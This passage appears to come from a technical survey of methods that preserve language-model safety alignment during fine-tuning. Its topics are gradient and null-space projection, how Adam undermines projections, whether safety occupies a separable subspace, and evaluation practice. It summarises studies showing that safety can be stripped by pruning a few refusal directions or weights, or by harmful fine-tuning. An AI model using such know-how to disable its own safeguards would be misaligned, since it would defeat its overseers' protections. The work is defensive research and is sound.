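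SafeMERGE normally selects layers by the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates. When it used the distance between them instead, its harmful score on Llama-3.1 with GSM8K rose from 8.80 to 17.40, and its accuracy fell from 78.50% to 42.10%. The paper concludes that direction is a better guide than size. However, 42.10% is far below the 73.80% that the model scored before any fine-tuning, and blending two working adapters shouldn't normally do that much harm, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

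Marchenko Breneur and colleagues avoid the full-rank problem in their method, CSULoRA. They keep only enough of $V$'s singular directions to account for 95% of its squared size, which gives true projectors that are not the identity. They apply one to the adapter's outputs and one to its inputs, which splits the update into four blocks. The block inside both subspaces stays as it is, and the others shrink by an amount that requires no threshold to tune. Each is multiplied by $1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is that block's squared size divided by the sum of the aligned block's squared size and 5% of the whole update's. If the aligned block has a squared size of 1 and the only other block has 4, then $\lambda = 4/1.25 = 3.2$, and the second block keeps about 24% of its size.

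With the same unsafe data, CSULoRA lowered the attack success rate to 1.73% on Llama-3.2-3B and 1.35% on Gemma-3-4B, both below the models' rates before training. It kept about 60% of the instruction-following gain from fine-tuning for Llama and all of it for Gemma. Each figure comes from one training run, and attack success was judged using a list of refusal patterns.

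## Keeping the constraint intact through the optimizer, and what it costs

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the weights move along the projected gradient. But language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, whose steps can point in a different direction from the gradient. If the gradient is projected before the optimizer computes its step, the step may still violate the constraint.

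### How Adam undoes a projection

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, weight $i$ moves by

$$\Delta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

In the two-weight example, the task gradient was $(1,-3)$, the safety gradient was $(1,1)$, and projection gave $(2,-2)$. Suppose the first weight's recent gradients typically have size 4 and the second's typically have size 1. If we ignore momentum, Adam multiplies the two entries by 0.25 and 1, which gives $(0.5,-2)$. Its dot product with the safety gradient is $-1.5$, so a step of size 0.1 raises the safety loss by about 0.15. Without projection, Adam would have raised it by 0.275, so projecting first avoided less than half of the increase.

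Null-space constraints fail in the same way. Suppose one row of a weight change is $(2,-2)$ and a stored input is $(1,1)$. The row doesn't change the layer's output for that input, because their dot product is zero. If the optimizer rescales the row to $(0.5,-2)$, the output shifts by $-1.5$.

Let $s_i$ be the scale that Adam applies to weight $i$, and $\bar s$ the average scale. Because $r \cdot g' = 0$, the dot product after rescaling is

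$$\sum_i s_i\, r_i\, g'_i = \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\, r_i\, g'_i .$$

This is zero if every weight has the same scale. It is also small if the scales are unrelated to whether the two gradients have the same sign at each weight, because the positive and negative terms then mostly cancel. That may often be the case in a model with billions of weights, but it needs to be measured.

Adam can also restore movement that the projection was meant to suppress. If projection shrinks a weight's gradient a hundredfold at every step, the $\sqrt{v}$ that Adam divides by shrinks a hundredfold too, and the weight moves about as far as before. This matters most for null-space methods, which may remove a large share of each gradient.

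### Momentum, weight decay and step size

Momentum, the averaging in $m$, preserves the constraint when the protected directions never change. NSPO uses one fixed projection, so its past gradients and their average all lie in the same null space. OGPSA and SafeGrad recompute their directions during training, and old gradients are guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the old directions. Suppose $m$ is $(2,-2)$ and the reference gradient changes to $(0.5,1)$. The new projected gradient is $(2,-1)$, which is perpendicular to the new reference gradient. With Adam's default of 90% weight on the old average, $m$ becomes $(2,-1.9)$. Its dot product with the new reference gradient is $-0.9$, so the update raises the protected loss even though the latest gradient was projected correctly.

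Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero. AdamW applies it directly to the weights, so it bypasses the gradient projection. Each step multiplies a layer's stored outputs by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay rate. Niu and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a decay rate of 0.01. Even with one step for each of their 11,000 prompts, this would shrink the outputs by only about 0.01%. With the same decay rate and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, ten thousand steps would shrink them by 1%. The simplest solution is to set weight decay to zero, as Sun and colleagues did.

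Large steps cause a separate problem for methods that protect a loss, because the loss's curvature adds an error proportional to the square of the step length. Plain gradient descent takes shorter steps as the gradient shrinks, but Adam moves each weight by roughly $\eta$ however small the gradient is, so with Adam only a lower learning rate reduces this error. Null-space methods avoid this error because their constraint holds for a step of any size.

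### Projecting the step instead of the gradient

The remedy is to let the optimizer propose a step and then project that. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced it for null spaces in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*. In their method, Adam-NSCL, Adam computes a candidate update from the ordinary gradient, and the code projects the candidate into the approximate null space of the old tasks' features. The same idea works with reference gradients, where the rule is

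$$\Delta' = \Delta - U(U^\top \Delta).$$

$\Delta$ should include momentum, rescaling and weight decay, so that nothing changes the step afterwards.

Adam-NSCL treats singular values up to a chosen multiple of the smallest one as zero, according to *LibContinual* (2025), a code library for continual learning. This cutoff grows with the amount of stored data, so it avoids the problem with NSPO's fixed cutoff.

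The order of operations is easy to get wrong when copying the method. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) uses Adam-NSCL as a component but presents its update as a plain gradient multiplied by the projection matrix. Implementing that formula and then passing the result to Adam would break the constraint again.

Projecting the step doesn't eliminate forgetting, because the null space is still approximate. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) lists Adam-NSCL's results on three sequences of image-classification tasks, where accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 2.98, 3.66 and 7.19 points. EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights more heavily, lost about as much (2.83, 3.72 and 6.71 points), but its final average accuracy was 4 to 7 points lower than Adam-NSCL's.

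Projecting Adam's step can also give a direction that raises the training loss on the new task. Projecting the gradient itself never does this. Suppose the task gradient is $(-1,-2)$, the safety gradient is $(1,1)$, and Adam scales the two coordinates by 1 and 0.25. The rescaled gradient is $(-1,-0.5)$, and projecting out the safety gradient gives $(-0.25,0.25)$. Its dot product with the task gradient is $-0.25$, so subtracting it raises the task loss.

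A different correction avoids this. Write $S$ for the diagonal matrix of Adam's scales, and use

$$d = Sg - \frac{r \cdot Sg}{r \cdot Sr}\,Sr .$$

This vector is perpendicular to $r$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its dot product with $g$ is never negative. In the example it is $(0.2,-0.2)$, which lowers the task loss. Momentum weakens the guarantee about the dot product, as it does for Adam without projection. Using one or two reference gradients adds little overhead.

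### What NSPO, OGPSA and SafeGrad do

The SafeGrad, OGPSA and NSPO papers all project the gradient and then write the update as a plain gradient step. Their theory is consistent with that update, but SafeGrad and the code in OGPSA's repository train with AdamW. The OGPSA and NSPO papers don't list an optimizer among their training settings.

Yi and colleagues plot the cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient during training on data that is 25% harmful. It is negative throughout before surgery and exactly zero afterwards. This confirms that the projection code works, but the cosine is measured before AdamW rescales the gradient. A more useful check is to save the weights before and after a step and take the dot product of their difference with a fresh reference gradient.

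Projecting the gradient before the optimizer evidently still helps. OGPSA protected factual answers when Sun and colleagues refreshed its directions but barely protected them when they did not, so some of the constraint must have survived the optimizer. It is still unclear how much more protection projecting the optimizer's step would give, but one extra run of each method could show this.

### Which LoRA factor to project

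A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by $BA$, so a null-space constraint on the stored inputs $K$ becomes $BAK = 0$. This holds for every $B$ only if $AK = 0$, which means projecting $A$ on its right side, where it receives the layer's input. $B$ can then train freely.

The starting value of $A$ needs projecting as well as its gradient, because LoRA normally starts $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero. If the only stored input is $(1,1)$ and $A$ starts at $(1,0)$, projected gradients can only add multiples of $(1,-1)$ to $A$, so $A$ always gives 1 for the stored input. Once $B$ has trained to 0.5, the adapter shifts the protected output by 0.5. Projecting the starting value turns $A$ into $(0.5,-0.5)$, which gives 0 for the stored input. Adam's later updates can still make the rows of $A$ no longer orthogonal to the stored input, so the safest approach is to project $A$ itself after every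 step.

Projecting the gradient of $B$ on its left side instead protects a set of output directions, as SaLoRA's projection does. Restricting $B$'s updates to the null space of its own inputs would be nearly useless, because those inputs are the vectors $Ak$, which have only as many coordinates as the adapter's rank. In a rank-8 adapter, the vectors from thousands of stored tokens would span all eight dimensions and leave $B$ unable to train.

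Methods that protect a loss should project the gradients of the adapter's parameters, which can give a different result from projecting the gradient of the full matrix. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix, factor $A$ receives the gradient $B^\top G$ and factor $B$ receives $GA^\top$. For example, suppose a layer has one output, with $A = (1,0)$, $B = 0$, a task gradient of $(1,-3)$ and a safety gradient of $(1,1)$. The full gradients conflict, with a dot product of $-2$. But the adapter can currently change only the first weight, where both gradients equal 1, so there is no conflict to remove. The rule should treat the gradients of $A$ and $B$ as one long vector, because projecting each factor separately imposes two constraints where one is enough.

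GuardSpace and SaLoRA avoid the optimizer problem because their projections are fixed parts of the layer, which updates to $A$ and $B$ cannot change. For a provider that trains adapters, this seems the most reliable way to enforce a null-space constraint.

### Measured costs

The three papers measure cost in different units, so only the percentage increases allow even a rough comparison:

| Method | Measure | Without projection | With projection | Increase | Alternative tested |
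|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGPSA, supervised fine-tuning | Training time | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 56 min | 61% | Replay, 4 h 5 min (125%) |
| NSPO, Llama-3-8B | Seconds per step | 81.2 | 84.8 | 5% | KL penalty, 108.5 (34%) |
| NSPO, Qwen2.5-7B | Seconds per step | 94.3 | 102.3 | 8% | KL penalty, 128.9 (37%) |
| SafeGrad, cross-entropy | GB-hours of GPU memory | 7.32 | 14.43 | 97% | Lisa, 18.31 (150%) |
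| SafeGrad, KL loss | GB-hours of GPU memory | 7.32 | 27.71 | 279% | Lisa, 18.31 (150%) |

SafeGrad needs a lot of extra compute because it calculates a second gradient at every step. Its KL loss also requires a forward pass through a reference model, which takes up memory. Much of the reference model's overhead looks avoidable. The model never changes and SafeGrad uses only 100 safety prompts, so a provider could compute the reference probabilities once and store them. With LoRA, the reference model is just the base model with the adapter switched off, so no second copy is needed.

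OGPSA's extra time is harder to explain. Training took 61% longer than ordinary fine-tuning but processed only 11% more tokens (4.39 million against 3.97 million). The extra tokens match eight refreshes with all 400 reference examples, which add 3,200 examples to the 30,000 used for training. Projecting a gradient with billions of entries at every step, across several GPUs, may account for much of the remaining time. The relative overhead should be larger for DPO, since sixteen refreshes would add 6,400 reference pairs to only 10,000 training pairs, but Sun and colleagues report overhead only for supervised fine-tuning. They don't report memory use, but storing two directions for a model with 7 billion weights would take about 28 GB at two bytes per number.

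NSPO adds little overhead, partly because its projection is fixed and the reinforcement-learning step it modifies is already slow, since the model has to generate its own answers. It is also faster than standard GRPO because it drops the KL penalty and so doesn't need a reference model. Its peak memory was about 3 GB higher than that of GRPO without the penalty. The code keeps only one layer's projection matrix on the GPU at a time.

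Niu and colleagues give a different reason for the low overhead. They compare the projection, which takes on the order of $d^3$ operations for a layer of width $d$, with the forward and backward passes, which take $n^2d + nd^2$ for $n$ tokens. They argue that the projection is negligible because $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. In their own experiments, however, $n$ was smaller than $d$. The maximum length was 512 tokens, while the hidden states are 4,096 wide in Llama-3-8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. With $n = 512$ and $d = 4{,}096$, their formula implies that the projection takes about seven times as much compute as processing one sequence. The measured overhead is low because the code projects once per step, while each step processes many sequences. The whole batch therefore needs to contain many more tokens than the layer is wide, and the overhead would be more noticeable with small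 batches or very wide models.

Projecting the step need not add much more overhead than projecting the gradient. In *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026), Adam-NSCL, which projects the step, added 0.8% to 3.5% overhead on a model with 256 million weights as the number of protected directions per layer rose from 2 to 16, while OGP, which projects the gradient, added 0.6% to 3.0%. OGP also forgot less at every setting (8.6 against 10.4 with 16 directions), so projecting the step may not always work better. However, the paper also proposes a repair for Adam, and the OGP runs may include it.

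### Choosing the data instead of editing the gradient

Another way to avoid the extra work at each step is to find and leave out conflicting examples before training begins. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, do this for models that learn medicine, law or finance. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Selection (OGS), protects general skills rather than safety.

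OGS averages the gradients of 400 examples of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following into a reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$. Each candidate training example with gradient $g_i$ then gets the score

$$1 - |\cos(g_i, g_{\text{ref}})| ,$$

and OGS favours examples that score close to 1. To save time, it computes these gradients on a small model from the same family, such as Qwen3-0.6B for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3. A policy trained by reinforcement learning decides which clusters of examples to draw from, and mixes in general examples whose gradients conflict with the domain training. The large model then trains with an ordinary optimizer.

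The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-8B trained on a tenth of the domain data, with three tests in each average:

| Selection | Domain accuracy | General accuracy | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.9 | 69.1 | none |
| Perpendicular examples only | 59.5 | 71.2 | 5% |
| Replay of general examples only | 52.0 | 71.8 | 5% |
| Both (OGS) | 60.2 | 72.1 | 8% |
| Both, with gradients from the 8B model | 60.5 | 72.3 | 1,400% |

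Using the small model barely reduced accuracy. Replay helped general skills slightly more than choosing perpendicular examples did, but choosing those examples produced nearly all of the domain gain. The theory doesn't predict that gain, because an example's gradient can be perpendicular to a general-skills gradient whether or not the example is useful for learning medicine.

Whether OGS has a lower computational overhead than projection depends on the projection method. Zhang, Tian and colleagues estimate an overhead of 100% for gradient surgery, which agrees with SafeGrad's 97%, and under 1% for OGS. But the OGS estimate assumes that a model with half a billion weights is used to select data for one with 70 billion. The overhead they measured for OGS was 8%, which is no lower than NSPO's.

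OGS also gives a weaker guarantee than projection. It filters examples by a threshold, so small conflicts remain and can add up over many steps. The small and large models' cosines have a rank correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7, so some examples that pass the filter on the small model will conflict on the large one. Adam can also turn a perpendicular gradient into a conflicting step, as it can after projection. The experiments compare OGS only with other ways of selecting data, so they don't show whether it preserves as much skill as projection.

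## Can safety and skill directions be told apart?

Besides taking computing time and memory, projection removes part of the training gradient, and that part no longer helps the model learn the new task. All the methods so far assume that this loss is small, which is true only if the protected directions are few and overlap little with the directions needed for the new training.

### What overlap costs

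Suppose a share $s$ of the training gradient's length lies inside the protected subspace. By Pythagoras, projection leaves $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ of the length. A small step lowers the task loss in proportion to the square of what remains, so progress falls faster than length does:

| Share of length inside the protected subspace | Length left | First-order progress left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 99% |
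| 50% | 87% | 75% |
| 90% | 44% | 19% |
| 99% | 14% | 2% |

At 90%, a developer could recover the lost progress by raising the learning rate about fivefold. But the bound on how much curvature can make the safety loss drift grows with the square of the learning rate, so it would rise about 28-fold. Protecting fewer directions would also recover progress, but would expose more of the safety behaviour.

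Unrelated directions overlap very little in a large model. If a layer's output has $d$ dimensions and the method protects $k$ directions, on average $k/d$ of a random update's squared length lies in the protected subspace. For 10 directions out of 4,096, that is 0.24%. Researchers disagree about how far the overlap for real gradients exceeds this chance level.

### Evidence that safety gradients are narrow

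Zhang and colleagues based their projection method, SPF, on measurements of gradients in three open models. They arranged each gradient as one matrix per group of weights, computed its singular values, and asked what share of the squared length the largest ones held:

| Model | Top 10, safety | Top 10, mathematics | Top 10, code | Top 100, safety | Top 100, mathematics | Top 100, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
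| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Safety gradients are clearly more concentrated than task gradients, but task gradients are also quite concentrated, since ten directions account for a third to a half of their squared length.

Some of the difference in rank may come from the length and variety of the text rather than from safety. Each token adds a rank-one matrix to a layer's gradient, so the gradient of a one-line refusal can't have a higher rank than its number of tokens. Refusals also resemble one another, while solutions to mathematics problems are long and varied. The gradient of short, repetitive, harmless replies would be a good control, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

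They also compared the safety gradient from one example with the gradient from a full batch, using the overlap score

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U_1^\top U_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

where the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the two sets of singular vectors, $k_1$ and $k_2$ in number. The score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. It exceeded 0.8 for the main directions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) likewise found that safety gradients have low rank and that a single refusal approximates the full batch well.

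Whether a score of 0.8 is impressive depends on the number of directions in each set. With ten directions in each, chance would give about 0.002. If the batch contributed 2,000 directions out of 4,096, chance would give about 0.5. The score can also reach 1 when the single example misses directions that the batch spans. For instance, an example that spans one direction lies wholly inside a batch that spans that direction and two others. SPF gave nearly the same attack rates with one example as with an average over 64, which is better evidence for using one example.

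A low-rank safety subspace can still overlap with skill directions, so the overlap has to be measured separately. The near-zero cosines in Zhang and colleagues' training runs suggest that little of the task gradient lies along the safety gradient itself. But SPF protects whole output directions, where the overlap may be larger. Protecting 100 directions noticeably lowered the mathematics score, although 100 random directions out of 4,096 would hold only about 2.4% of the task gradient's squared length. The extra safety directions probably also mattered for mathematics.

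### Safety-critical parts of Llama-2

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) provided earlier support for the idea that safety occupies a small, separable part of a model in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B-Chat and located safety by deleting parts of the model. For each layer, they collected the outputs produced during refusals and found the output directions that accounted for most of those outputs. They did the same for ordinary instructions.

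Wei and colleagues deleted the single most important refusal direction out of 4,096. This made the model unsafe, but it also cut average accuracy on six language-understanding tests from 0.58 to 0.38, so that direction also mattered for general ability. They then deleted only the part of the refusal directions perpendicular to the main directions for ordinary instructions. Removing the top six refusal directions in this way, while sparing the top 96 for ordinary instructions, raised the attack success rate from about zero to 0.71 and left accuracy at 0.58. They also separated individual weights, which they call neurons, in a similar way. Deleting under 3% of the weights raised attack success rates close to 1 while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

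These results show that some of what refusals depend on lies outside the main skill directions. Whether all of it does remains unknown, because the procedure discards the part that safety and skill share. The overlap between safety and skill was lower in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers, which is a problem for LoRA adapters that change only attention weights.

Freezing these weights preserved safety much less effectively than deleting them removed it. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety, then fine-tuned the model on harmless Alpaca instructions. Freezing 67% of all weights lowered the attack rate from 0.53 to 0.23 with 10 training examples, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 with 100. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports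 a similar result on six newer models. Freezing the layers up to the depth at which refusal could be restored did not preserve refusal when the models were fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

### Evidence that safety has no subspace of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption behind projection more directly. In each layer, they selected the leading output directions of the alignment matrix, which Safe LoRA also uses. They fine-tuned the aligned model on school mathematics or on harmful answers from BeaverTails, and kept only the part of the update inside those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, the kept part should preserve much of the harmful behaviour and little of the mathematical skill.

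The share of the update's squared length inside the chosen directions grew in proportion to their number, for both kinds of training and also for random directions, so there was no evidence of a special subspace in this measure. Behaviour was less uniform, as the next table shows for the case where Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is on GSM8K after mathematics training, and harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's rating of answers to AdvBench prompts, from 1 (safest) to 5, after harmful training.

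| Model | Accuracy before | Full update | Alignment directions | Random directions | Harmfulness before | Full update | Alignment directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
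| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading alignment directions amplify useful and harmful training alike, and so are directions of general sensitivity. This description fits the two smallest models well but the two 7B models less well. In the 7B models, the alignment directions kept clearly more of the harm than random directions did, but almost no more of the mathematical skill. On Llama-2, they kept 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. The top alignment directions may therefore be somewhat specific to safety in larger models, though the differences in accuracy are within the noise of the test.

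In a more realistic test, where 20% of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics, the small difference between alignment and random directions disappeared on Llama-2 but not on Qwen-2.5 7B. With a quarter of the directions kept, Llama-2's harmfulness was 1.91 with either alignment or random directions. Qwen's was 1.55 with alignment directions and 1.40 with random ones, almost the same gap as after purely harmful training, and its accuracy was 0.75 with both. Ponkshe and colleagues also tried removing the alignment directions from this mixed update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they removed random directions, but mathematical skill fell faster. They also checked whether projection had simply made two Qwen models refuse more, and found that refusals of harmless XSTest prompts stayed at 3–6%.

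They next compared the leading directions of different updates, using the score $\phi$ above. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. In every layer of every model, the update from harmful training overlapped more with the update from mathematics training than with the alignment update, although harmful training and alignment push safety in opposite directions.

Comparing activations gave a similar result. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 prompts each from MATH, BeaverTails and ToxiGen through the models and compared the hidden states at the last token. The hidden states for the two harmful collections, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for MATH. The same was true when they replaced the MATH prompts with harmless ones from a dataset about refusals.

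### How both findings can hold

Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient of a refusal loss at one point in training, while Ponkshe and colleagues measured the total change in weights over a whole training run. A low-rank gradient on one dataset identifies the directions that matter most for those examples at that moment, but changes in other directions can still damage safety. For example, if a weight multiplies a feature that is zero for the safety examples, its gradient on them is zero, even if that feature decides how the model responds to a different kind of harmful prompt. *Safety Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that a subspace estimated from finite data is far smaller than the space of all parameters, so protecting it leaves many other directions open.

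The alignment matrix is also a poor stand-in for safety because it includes what the model learned about following instructions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) notes that it includes what the model learned about human preferences too. We should therefore expect some of its leading directions to be general.

Ponkshe and colleagues tried to isolate safety by fine-tuning base models only on safe answers, and their conclusions did not change. But this training produced only weakly safe models. Llama-2's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat version scored 1.74. A subspace taken from such a small improvement is a weak test of whether a safety subspace exists.

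The overlap score itself can also hide a separation. It compares only output directions, while a weight change has an input side too. Take the two changes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both write to the first output, so their overlap score is 1, but their dot product is zero because they respond to different inputs. A method that protects output directions, such as SPF or SaLoRA, would treat them as the same, while GuardSpace's input-side projection could distinguish them. So high overlap in Ponkshe and colleagues' test is compatible with the near-zero cosines that Zhang and colleagues found.

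A similar limit applies to activations. If the activations from two sets of prompts shared 99 of their 100 main directions, they would score 0.99 even if the remaining direction determined whether the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering methods can find directions that control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute that such directions form a stable subspace that keeps its role during fine-tuning.

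### When the overlap changes during training

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a task gradient can start out perpendicular to the safety directions and still drift into them. A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates the mechanism. Its safety loss is $\lambda b^2/2$, which depends only on $b$, and its task loss is $a + \gamma ab$. If training starts at $a = b = 0$, the initial task gradient is $(1, 0)$, which is perpendicular to the safety direction.

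Training for a time $t$ (the number of steps times the learning rate) lowers $a$ to about $-t$. The gradient for $b$ is $\gamma a$, or about $-\gamma t$, so training starts to push $b$ upward. By then, $b$ has reached about $\gamma t^2/2$ and the safety loss is about $\lambda\gamma^2 t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by sixteen. Springer and colleagues prove the same fourth-power growth for early training in a general model, on the idealized assumption that the model starts at the optimum for safety.

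They conclude that null-space projections and other first-order defences address only the model's state at the start of training. Their mechanism does not support a conclusion this broad. In the example, a projection that removed the $b$ component from every update would keep $b$ at zero. The danger comes from measuring the overlap once, finding none, and training without protection, or from continuing to project out old directions after the sensitive ones have moved.

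### A check to run before training

The energy-kept ratio that Ponkshe and colleagues used can serve as a diagnostic. For a protected basis $U$ and a gradient $G$, it is

$$E(G) = \frac{\lVert U^\top G \rVert_F^2}{\lVert G \rVert_F^2},$$

the share of the gradient's squared length that projection would remove. The length left is $\sqrt{1 - E}$. The procedure below is a suggestion based on their measure:

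1. Build $U$ exactly as the chosen method will, from the data meant to represent the protected behaviour. For a method that protects inputs, use $GU$ in place of $U^\top G$.
2. Compute $E$ for the gradient of the training data, averaged over several batches so that sampling noise doesn't hide the overlap.
3. Compute $E$ for protected examples of a different kind, such as a category of harm that played no part in building $U$.
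4. Compare both with the chance level, $k/d$, and report attention and feed-forward layers separately.

| Share for held-out protected examples | Share for the training data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Well above chance | Small | Use the projection, which should cost little learning |
| Well above chance | Large | Protect fewer directions, or compare with a tuned weighted loss |
| Near chance | Any | Rebuild the basis from broader data, because it misses much of the behaviour |

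A training share can be well above chance even when projection would remove little of the gradient. With 10 protected directions out of 4,096, a share of 0.05 is about twenty times the chance level, so the directions are not truly distinct, but projection would still leave 97% of the gradient's length. With a share of 0.81, only 44% would remain. No source gives a threshold, but 0.2 seems a sensible point to reconsider, since projection would then remove a fifth of the first-order progress.

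If a method projects only when gradients conflict, the sign of the dot product also matters, because the method removes nothing from the update while the gradients agree, even if they overlap heavily. Repeating the measurement during training would detect the drift that Springer and colleagues describe.

The ratio predicts how much projection will slow learning, but not how much safety it will preserve. In Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments, alignment directions and random directions accounted for equal shares of the update's squared length but had different effects on behaviour. A short pilot run can test the effect on safety. After a few hundred steps of training without protection, one can remove the protected directions from the resulting update and measure the attack success rate. The controls are the same update with a random subspace of equal size removed, and the whole update shrunk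 to the length of the projected one. If removing the protected directions lowers the attack success rate no more than the controls do, the basis has not isolated safety, even if its rank is low.

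## Measuring how much was retained

Judging whether a projection protected a behaviour takes scores from trained models and a fair way to compare them.

### A procedure

1. Score three models on the same tests: the untouched model, one trained without projection, and one trained with it. Use the same prompts, sampling settings and judge for all three. Sun and colleagues did this for their ten main benchmarks but not for mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Qwen solved 89.61% of GSM8K problems without projection and 90.83% with it. Their table omits the original model's score, so it can't show whether training had damaged the model's mathematics at all.

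2. Compare the models at equal gain on the trained objective. Save checkpoints throughout the unprojected run, repeat it at several learning rates, and pick the checkpoint that did as well on the trained goal as the projected model.

3. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds, and report the range as well as the mean.

4. Test skills and kinds of harm that the protected data doesn't cover, and include harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

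5. Report each test separately, with the share of the loss that projection avoided:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{projected}} - s_{\text{plain}}}{s_{\text{untouched}} - s_{\text{plain}}} .$$

An $R$ of 1 means that projection prevented the whole loss, and 0 means that it prevented none of it. For Qwen after SFT, $R$ is $(63.03 - 57.30)/(64.33 - 57.30) = 0.82$ on IFEval and 0.03 on AdvGLUE. It is 0.81 on MMLU, but that value is very uncertain because the loss was only 1.5 points and each score has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, assuming a test of 1,400 questions, which is consistent with the scores. Plain training caused no loss on GPQA, so $R$ is undefined there.

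### How much identical runs differ

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the variation that step 3 addresses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, five times each with different seeds, and counted how many of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over Dolly, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Many published differences between defences are smaller than this 0.09 range.

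Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. Part of this variation comes from random sampling of the answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that verdicts on Llama 3.1 8B flipped for 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0, where sampling is least random, and for 23.6% at temperature 1. Testing only at temperature 0 therefore misses the variation that users see at higher temperatures.

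Fraser and colleagues accept that repeated runs are expensive, but they ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be more useful than single runs of five models.

### Where OGPSA's average gain comes from

Sun and colleagues summarize their results with an average gain, which also appears in their abstract. For each of the ten benchmarks, they divide the change in score by the untouched model's score, and then take the plain mean. After SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average gain was 33.9% without projection and 39.1% with it. Recomputing it from the individual scores gives the same figures:

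| Benchmark | Relative change, SFT (%) | Relative change, SFT + OGPSA (%) | Effect of projection on the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | +32.8 | +33.6 | +0.1 |
| WildChat | +301.3 | +260.0 | −4.1 |
| Stereotype | +3.4 | +3.4 | 0.0 |
| StrongReject | +101.8 | +94.9 | −0.7 |
| SimpleQA | −76.3 | +8.4 | +8.5 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| MMLU | −2.0 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| IFEval | −10.9 | −2.0 | +0.9 |
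| HHH | −0.5 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| AdvGLUE | −10.4 | −10.1 | 0.0 |
| Mean | +33.9 | +39.1 | +5.1 |

SimpleQA contributes 8.5 points to a net difference of 5.1, so the other nine benchmarks together favour plain SFT. Accuracy on SimpleQA went from 0.79% to 3.61%. This small change has a large effect because each score is divided by the untouched model's score, which was only 3.33% on SimpleQA. One point on SimpleQA therefore moves the average 29 times as far as one point on the stereotype test, where the untouched model scored 96.74.

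Without SimpleQA, the average gain is 46.2% for SFT and 42.5% for SFT with projection, so the order reverses. The same calculation for all six settings gives:

| Model and training | Ten benchmarks, plain | Ten benchmarks, OGPSA | Without SimpleQA, plain | Without SimpleQA, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 33.9 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 42.5 |
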